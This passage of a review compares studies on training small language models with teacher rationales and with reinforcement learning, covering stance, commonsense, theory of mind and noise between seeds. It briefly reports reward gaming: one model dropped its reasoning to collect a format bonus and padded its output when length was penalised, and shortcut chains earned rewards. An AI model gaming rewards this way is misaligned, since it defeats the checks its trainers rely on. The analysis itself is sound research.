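| Reading comprehension | 28.2 → 39.4 | 63.9 → 68.0 | 80.8 → 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Stance | 44.5 → 51.0 | 67.8 → 74.3 | 87.0 → 89.4 | 89.2 |
| Chinese linguistics | 26.9 → 41.1 | 43.5 → 47.1 | 52.4 → 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Commonsense | 43.6 → 44.2 | 56.7 → 59.2 | 72.6 → 73.1 | 84.6 |
| **Average** | 35.8 → 43.9 | 58.0 → 62.2 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 78.0 |

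Align did better in all 12 comparisons. Each score comes from a single training run, so the small differences are weak evidence. The 0.5B model's gains of 11 points on reading comprehension and 14 on linguistics are hard to attribute to chance, but three of the four gains at 7B are under one point.

Shi and colleagues say that the trained models rival ones ten times their size. The 7B Align model beat the 72B model by 1.4 points on reading comprehension and 0.2 on stance, but trailed it by 5.0 points on linguistics and 11.5 on commonsense. Little of the 7B model's improvement came from rationales. Before training, it averaged 62.0% on these four tasks. Training on labels alone added 11.2 points, and rationales added another 1.1.

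The held-out tasks also resemble some of the training tasks. For example, a model that never trained on "stance" still trained on reading comprehension, and most stance items are questions about passages.

Another study shows how much a trained small model's advantage can depend on familiar data. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to judge whether a message to a chatbot was safe. All of them beat an 8-billion-parameter model that was only prompted on test messages from the training dataset. But they flagged 27% to 66% of harmless messages that looked harmful, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%.

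Training on rationales also taught Shi and colleagues' models to explain labels. The team gave several models the correct answers and had annotators compare their explanations on 50 items per task. The annotators judged the 7B model's explanations about as good as Hunyuan-Turbo's and better than the 72B model's, even on a task left out of its training. This comparison tests whether a model can justify a given answer, not whether it can show how it reached one.

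The 7B model's explanations also contained errors. One passage stated that Shanghai doesn't produce tea, and one of the options was that a district of Shanghai grows it. The model wrote that this option had nothing to do with the passage, although the passage contradicts it.

### Earlier results from 2023 and 2024

Separate losses for labels and rationales are older than Align. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained T5 models, Google's older text-to-text models, on rationales from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. A tag at the start of each input told the student whether to output the label or the rationale. The combined loss was:

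**loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss**

When λ is 1, this is essentially the Align loss. The table shows accuracy in percent for a 220-million-parameter student on two entailment datasets and one commonsense dataset.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 |
| Rationale, then label | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 |
| Separate label and rationale outputs | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 |

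Putting the rationale before the label made little difference, but training the student to produce them as separate outputs helped on all three datasets. With an eighth of the e-SNLI training data, the student beat label-only training on the full set. A much smaller teacher, with 20 billion parameters, gave most of the same benefit. Its rationales brought the student to 48.15% on ANLI and 63.25% on CommonsenseQA.

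The same year, *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) tried to make rationale-first training work by using many more tasks. It collected 1.84 million rationales for 1,060 tasks and used them to train Flan-T5, a version of T5 that had already learned to follow instructions. On 27 new datasets covering logic, counting and language, the 3-billion-parameter model's score with step-by-step reasoning rose from 34.1% to 38.4%, while its score with direct answers fell from 37.1% to 36.2%, so reasoning now did better than answering directly.

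In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained another 3-billion-parameter model, T0, on rationales for 163 tasks and tested it on 11 language datasets. Its score when answering directly rose from 51.4% to 59.7%, although the rationale always came first in the new training data. Of Shi and colleagues' three Reason models, only the 1.8B one gained about as much, and the other two gained less than two points. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so a direct answer always contained a valid label.

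CoT averaged 60.1% in that experiment, nearly the same as direct answers, but it raised the average on five entailment datasets by 2.9 points and lowered accuracy on one pronoun dataset by 15.4 points. The team had left sentiment and pronoun tasks out of the training collection because the teacher's rationales for them were short and uninformative. The method was therefore least useful for some of the tasks that depend most on close reading.

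In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) asked what a student model learns from a rationale. They trained GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B on three sets of commonsense questions, with rationales from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale is that bodybuilders are typically stronger.

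In some versions, they scrambled the words of each rationale. In others, they replaced the rationale with 15 words, which were either the words in it that most influenced the answer or words similar in meaning to the label. The table gives the average accuracy over the three students and three datasets.

| Training output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then label | 69.9% |
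| Scrambled rationale, then label | 32.7% |
| Label, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 72.0% |
| Label, then the 15 most influential words | 74.2% |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 64.8% |

Student models did best when the label came before the rationale, and with that arrangement the order of the words in the rationale hardly mattered. For the baseball question, "strength", "throw" and "faster" seem to help even out of order, because they relate to the fact that links the question to its answer. Words that were only similar to the label didn't help. So these students were not learning to follow an argument, at least not in a way that affected their answers.

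Word order mattered a great deal when the rationale came first. A student model trained that way has to write its own rationale before answering, and if the rationales it was trained on were scrambled, the ones it writes will be too.

### Two small stance models

*Reasoner Outperforms* (Yuan, Xi and Singh, 2024) applied rationale distillation to English tweets about targets such as atheism and Hillary Clinton. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales after seeing the correct labels. The students were T5 and Flan-T5 models with 80 to 780 million parameters, trained on about 3,000 tweets. The score is the average F1 for "favor" and "against", in percent.

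| Student | Labels only | Rationale, then label | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 80M | 60.8 | 50.1 | 64.7 |
| T5, 250M | 65.5 | 58.5 | 67.4 |
| T5, 780M | 68.5 | 64.5 | 76.8 |
| Flan-T5, 80M | 66.3 | 54.1 | 66.8 |
| Flan-T5, 250M | 73.6 | 60.9 | 74.5 |
| Flan-T5, 780M | 78.8 | 72.3 | 79.7 |

GPT-3.5 scored 70.2 without any training on the task. The best student scored 9.6 points higher, but training on labels alone accounts for 8.6 of those points, and the rationales added only about one.

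The scores in the last column are also biased upward, because Yuan and colleagues tried nine label weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best score for each model. Even if all nine weights worked equally well, choosing the highest score would add about a quarter of a point for a typical Flan-T5 model, and those models gained 0.5 to 1.0 points. For the 80M T5 model, whose scores varied widely between runs, this choice could account for nearly all of the 3.9-point gain. The 780M T5 model gained 8.3 points with little variation between runs, which is much stronger evidence that rationales helped.

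In *LOGIC*, Lee et al. (2024) trained BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on the VAST stance dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote background on each target, which BART received as part of its input. It also wrote short and long rationales for the labels, which BART learned to generate after giving its label.

| Version of the student | F1, no rationales | F1, with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| No background on the target | 77.2 | 77.1 |
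| Background from Wikipedia | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Background from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.4 | 81.1 |

These scores are on development data, which the team also used to adjust the model. Explanations helped only when the student model had background information on the target. Lee et al. suggest that this background gives the student the context it needs to learn from the explanations. This makes the method less practical, since someone has to supply background for every new target, even after training.

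The full model scored 79.5 on the test set, compared with 77.3 for the best earlier system. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most 65.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at most 53.5, but neither had trained on the dataset. So a teacher that labels stances poorly can still write useful rationales, as long as it is given the correct labels.

### Where the results conflict

The next table compares the studies. Each figure is the change in score for small models, in points, relative to training without rationales.

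| Study | Teacher | Rationale first, written when tested | Label first | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Hunyuan-Turbo | −12.6 to −8.5 | −5.3 to −4.1 | +0.3 to +3.6 |
| Hsieh and colleagues, three language datasets | PaLM 540B | −0.8 to +0.5 | – | +1.1 to +6.0 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Mistral 7B | +3.8 to +6.9 | +6.6 to +10.0 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | −12.7 to −4.0 | – | +0.5 to +8.3 |
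| Lee et al. | GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | −0.1 to +1.7 | – |

Rationale-first training did worse than the alternatives in all four studies that compared them. Only student models trained this way have to write a rationale before they answer, so mistakes in the rationale can lead to wrong answers.

The studies disagree about whether rationale-first training is better than training on labels alone. Yuan and colleagues attribute their losses to a small training set, but Shi and colleagues found equally large losses with about 18,000 to 28,000 training items per task. The type of task can't fully explain the disagreement either, because on CommonsenseQA, rationale-first training raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points for Wadhwa and colleagues and lowered it by 0.8 points for Hsieh and colleagues.

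Those two studies gave their teacher models different instructions, which may matter. Wadhwa and colleagues gave their teacher the correct answer, while Hsieh and colleagues had PaLM work out the answer itself, so some of its rationales probably supported a wrong answer. The student models also differed, so comparing the studies can't show whether the instructions mattered.

Results for label-first training conflict even more sharply, and the most likely cause is the length of the rationales. Rationales in Wadhwa and colleagues' data averaged 36 tokens. A 2-token label would make up about 5% of an output that length, compared with about 0.8% if the rationale were 250 tokens.

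Alderete and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their setup was close to Shi and colleagues' smallest one, with a 400-million-parameter model and 29,095 training items. Both teams used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. But Alderete and colleagues' rationales were one sentence long, and adding them after the label raised accuracy by 4.0 points. Adding a sentence of the same length with no relevant content didn't raise accuracy, so the benefit didn't come simply from training on more tokens.

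In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a larger student, Mistral 7B, to rate chatbot replies and other conversations on a five-point scale. Adding explanations to the ratings improved the results in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating type. Explanations of 25 to 50 words gave much of the benefit. Some kinds of random text also helped, provided they shared vocabulary with the real explanations, which fits Wadhwa and colleagues' finding about scrambled rationales.

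However, Shah and colleagues measured loss on the ratings, not the share of ratings that were correct. If a model gives a wrong rating with 60% confidence and later gives the same rating with 99% confidence, its loss rises sharply but its accuracy doesn't change. Test loss often rose after the first pass through the data for the models trained on ratings alone, and growing overconfidence could be part of the reason. The advantage may therefore be smaller in accuracy than in loss.

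The best label weight also differs between studies. Shi and colleagues got their best averages with equal weights, while four of Yuan and colleagues' six models did best with a label weight of 0.3 or less. With only 3,000 tweets, labels alone may teach a model too little, which would make rationales more valuable. Several of those best weights may also be due to chance, since the Flan-T5 models gained at most one point from rationales at any weight.

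## Reinforcement learning and the noise between training runs

Rationale distillation needs a larger model to write the explanations. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward needs only correct labels, because the small model writes its own reasoning and a program checks the final answer. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model samples several outputs for one item, often eight, each with its own reasoning and label.
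2. A program gives each output a reward, for example 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. Training makes above-average outputs more probable and below-average ones less probable.

The comparison in step 3 gives each output a number called its advantage:

**advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

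Nothing in this procedure checks the reasoning. As *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) states formally, training reinforces any chain that leads to a correct answer.

With only a few possible labels, that includes many chains that reach the right label by luck. Suppose a model samples eight outputs for the cycle-lane post, where the correct label is "oppose". Two chains recognise the sarcasm and reach "oppose". The other six misread the post and end in one of the three labels at random, so on average two of them also reach "oppose". In that case, all four correct outputs get an advantage of +1, although two of them contain a misreading. Luck matters much less in a maths problem, because faulty reasoning seldom ends in the right number.

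Luck slows learning but doesn't reverse it. In this example, chains with sound reasoning always get +1, while a chain with a misreading gets +1 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, so it averages −0.33. A faulty habit that usually gives the right answer is more dangerous. If most training posts that mention a cost oppose their target, a chain that treats any mention of cost as opposition will often earn the reward, and training will strengthen it.

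### Judging research ideas

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B to compare research ideas. The model read a research goal and descriptions of two methods, then predicted which method had scored higher on a benchmark. The task tests more than understanding, because the answer depends on experiments that the text doesn't report.

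The team tested each of the 869 pairs in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table also includes DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which are variants of GRPO.

| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning after training |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 20.1% | – |
| None, thinking on | 25.3% | – |
| Labels only, direct answers | 77.1% | None |
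| Supervised training on reasoning | 37.5% | – |
| The same, then DAPO | 71.4% | Coherent |
| The same, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | Short and often superficial |
| DAPO alone | 72.7% | None |

Supervised training on reasoning reached 37.5%, and reinforcement learning added 34 points, which brought the model within six points of direct-answer training. But the 37.5% is a weak baseline. Those reasoning examples covered only 170 pairs, while direct-answer training drew on a set of more than 10,000. The reinforcement stage also used the larger set, so part of the 34-point gain probably came from seeing many more labels. More reasoning examples didn't help by themselves, as supervised training on GPT-5's reasoning about 1,369 pairs gave only 25.5%.

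In the last run in the table, the model stopped writing reasoning partway through training. The reward included a small bonus for including the markers around the reasoning, but the program did not check whether they contained anything. When the researchers penalised responses under 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before each label.

The outputs of the Dr. GRPO run still contained some reasoning, but it often justified the choice on the grounds that one idea was "more recent", even when neither description contained a date. The run had the same accuracy as the one with coherent chains, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

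Better reasoning didn't lead to better results on new data either. On 1,750 pairs from another team's dataset, the run with superficial reasoning scored 67.5%, the run with none 65.9%, label-only training 63.4%, and the run with coherent reasoning 61.8%. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, both runs that combined supervised reasoning with reinforcement learning beat label-only training by about three points. Mule and colleagues see this gain as a sign of more robust learning, but the results on the first dataset suggest that the quality of the reasoning didn't cause it.

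### When reasoning shrinks or stops mattering

Small models have also lost their reasoning when trained on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning taught a 7-billion-parameter model to write clear reasoning about beliefs. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer also reached high accuracy, but with much shorter and less meaningful responses.

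Shortcuts in the training data are one possible cause. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identifies simple rules that solve several popular theory-of-mind datasets. In ExploreToM, naming either the only room emphasised in the story or the last container mentioned answers 87% of the questions. The team trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on this dataset and on two others in which they found no such shortcuts. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

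| Training | ExploreToM (shortcuts) | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.8 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Reinforcement, direct answers | 96.1 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| Reinforcement, reasoning first | 94.3 | 89.1 | 90.0 |

On the two datasets without known shortcuts, the models that reasoned first did best. Shi and colleagues found the opposite after training on labels and rationales. The type of question may explain the difference. Among OpenToM's belief questions, reasoning added about 10 points over label-only training on those about what one person thinks another believes, but nothing on those about one person's beliefs.

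The 10-point gap on OpenToM between reinforcement learning with reasoning and with direct answers overstates the effect of reasoning. More than half of the gap comes from questions about a character's attitude, on which the direct-answer model stayed at its untrained level of 36%. Without those questions, reinforcement learning averages 91.3% with reasoning and 85.8% with direct answers, and label-only training averages 86.2%, so reasoning still adds about five points. Label-only training also used one twentieth of the learning rate used for reinforcement learning, so better settings might have narrowed its gap with reasoning.

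Shortcuts greatly affected the reasoning chains. Larger models rated the chains' logical consistency out of 10. Training on OpenToM raised the rating from 4.2 to 8.3, while training on ExploreToM lowered it from 4.5 to 1.0. Giving the untrained model the OpenToM chains without their final answers raised its accuracy from 46.4% to 74.7%. But in about 15% of its errors, the trained model reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong option.

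A useful chain of reasoning may still have little effect on the answer of the model that wrote it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting each chain short at every token and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, and the chains became less influential on 19. On puzzles where the trained model's chains had little influence and were too vague for another model to use, training without any reasoning gave similar accuracy.

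A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before the reinforcement stage helped. So did an extra reward for reasoning chains that influenced the answer and contained enough information to reach it, which improved the chains without lowering accuracy. None of the puzzles tests stance or grammar, so it is unclear whether either change would help on language tasks.

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on maths problems from GSM8K and tested them on 200 questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

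| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31.5 | 16.5 | 43.5 | 74.0 |
| GRPO | 25.0 | 5.5 | 72.0 | 75.5 |

A larger model also rated the reasoning from 0 to 1. At 14B, GRPO scored 0.75 and DPO scored 0.58, but at 1.5B they were nearly tied, at 0.12 and 0.13. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO is more promising for faithful reasoning in larger models. However, the ratings measure whether the reasoning is coherent and correct, and it can be both without affecting the model's answer.

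The 3B results suggest that something went wrong in training or in reading the answers, because the model scored only 5.5% on GSM8K, while Garcia's Qwen 2.5 3B solved 56% of the problems without this training. Mohammadi and colleagues blame training settings that they kept the same for every model size. They trained each combination of method and size only once, so they can't say how often such a failure would occur.

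### Predicting a stance before someone posts

*Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces STANCE-BENCH, which tests whether a model can predict the position a person will take in a discussion from that person's earlier comments. In ordinary stance detection, by contrast, the model reads the post that expresses the stance. STANCE-BENCH has 2,499 tasks drawn from 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with about six possible positions per discussion.

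Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 8B's average accuracy on the validation set slightly, from 21.4% to 25.0% after 150 updates. Accuracy then levelled off, reaching 25.4% after 300. The three training runs, which differed only in their random seed, gained 1.8, 6.4 and 3.9 points.

One likely reason is that most groups of outputs gave the training nothing to compare. If all eight outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Suppose each output had an independent 25% chance of being correct. The chance that all eight were wrong would then be:

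**0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10**

About 90% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers. In the actual runs, only 44% of groups had any difference in reward during the first 50 updates, and 40% during the last 50. The model mostly repeated the same answer within each group, whether right or wrong.

Agreement on wrong answers also limits how much voting can help. Qwen3 8B gave the correct stance at least once in four sampled answers on only 46% of tasks, so no method of choosing among those answers could have picked the correct one on the other 54%. When asked for four different predictions in one response, the model included the correct stance far more often, but it chose that stance only 29% of the time when it was among the four. Its overall accuracy fell from 26.9% to 20.6%.

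The table compares several methods on the 781 test tasks, with macro-F1 in percent.

| Method for Qwen3 8B | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Direct scoring: pick the most probable label, write nothing | 19.3 |
| Write a short rationale, a predicted comment and a label | 20.5 |
| Four such outputs, then a majority vote | 20.6 |
| Supervised training on real comments and labels | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.4 |
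| Combined method | 21.8 |

The combined method adds a separate reading of the person's history to the direct scores. The model looks at each relevant old comment by itself and estimates which position it supports. For each position, the score is then:

**combined score = *a* × direct score + *b* × evidence from old comments**

The researchers fitted the weights *a* and *b* on development data and left the model itself unchanged. The method beat direct scoring by 2.6 points. In the main statistical comparison, removing the evidence lowered performance by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.1 to 5.3), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

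Reinforcement learning beat its untrained baseline by 0.8 points, but the standard deviation between its three runs was almost one point. The short-rationale method's lead over direct scoring was also smaller than the variation between its runs. STANCE-BENCH therefore provides little evidence that written reasoning or reinforcement learning helps with this task.

### One model, three seeds

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) measured this kind of variation directly while training models to reason in Greek. The models aren't small in total size, at 21 to 36 billion parameters, but each uses only about 4 billion per token.

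The researchers trained a Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the training data and the starting values of the added parameters.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The training runs' average scores spanned 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Every difference between datasets or training methods found by comparing single runs was smaller than that span. The test used greedy decoding on a fixed set of questions, so the variation came from training.

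The error bars in most papers leave out this variation. They usually show only how much a score might change with different test questions, which was about ±3.4 points for this test.

### How many runs are enough?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula to estimate how many training runs a comparison needs:

**runs per method ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²**

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 4.4, the top of the fraction is about 14.3. For a difference of 6.3 points, the largest they had found between single runs, the fraction is 2.26. Squaring and doubling it gives 10.2, so each method needs 11 runs.

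| True difference (points) | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 6.3 | 11 |
| 5 | 17 |
| 3.2 | 40 |
| 2 | 102 |
| 1 | 407 |

With one run per method, an observed gap must exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant. The true difference would have to be about 20 points or more for a gap that large to be likely.

These limits depend on σ, which is estimated from only three runs and has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even if σ were 2.3, a gap between two single runs would have to exceed about six points to be distinguishable from noise. Zhao and colleagues' runs with Qwen3 8B were less noisy. The standard deviation in test accuracy was 0.9 points for reinforcement learning and 1.4 for supervised training, which would put the limits at roughly 2.5 and 4 points. A gain of one or two points from a single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence in either set-up.

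By these standards, the 34-point rise in Mule and colleagues' study is far too large to be noise. The six-point gap between direct-answer training and reinforcement learning is less certain to be real, and the 1.4-point gap between the run without reasoning and the coherent one means very little.

Comparing direct answers with reasoning in the same trained model is more reliable than comparing separately trained models, because a bad training run can lower both of the model's scores. Shi and colleagues compared the two within the same model in the 20 cases where reasoning did worse than direct answers with Align, but their small gain from Align over label-only training at 7B comes from separately trained models.

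But more runs can't correct a biased measurement. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models lost accuracy on commonsense questions, by an average of 3.0 points. When they repeated 300 of the questions and asked for only the letter of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The models lost accuracy only when they reasoned at length before answering.

### A random reward and a test of direct answers

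Reinforcement learning results need a further check, because a model's score can rise even if it learns nothing from the correct answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one version of their Qwen model with rewards for correct, complete and properly formatted answers, and another with random rewards. The first set of rewards cut the share of answers missing the requested final line from 24.1% to 2.5%, while the random rewards left it at 22.1%, so the model learned the format from the first set of rewards.

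Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2% with the useful rewards and to 74.0% with the random ones. The researchers don't count this as an improvement because it is smaller than the variation between seeds. Some of the rise may also come from the answers being easier to read, since their format improved so much.

Another experiment tested whether training only on reasoning harms direct answers. It used 9,751 items from 18 Greek language tasks, including entailment, sentiment and reading comprehension, and the prompts did not ask for reasoning. The Qwen model scored 68.0% before training, 68.3% after training only on reasoning, and 69.6% after a second stage that included direct-answer examples. These differences are too small to show that either kind of training helped or hurt.

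Similar training had made Shi and colleagues' 7B model much worse at answering commonsense questions directly. Unlike that model, the newer Qwen model already had a separate mode for answering without reasoning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that this mode still worked after reasoning-only training, with no unrequested reasoning in any of its direct answers.
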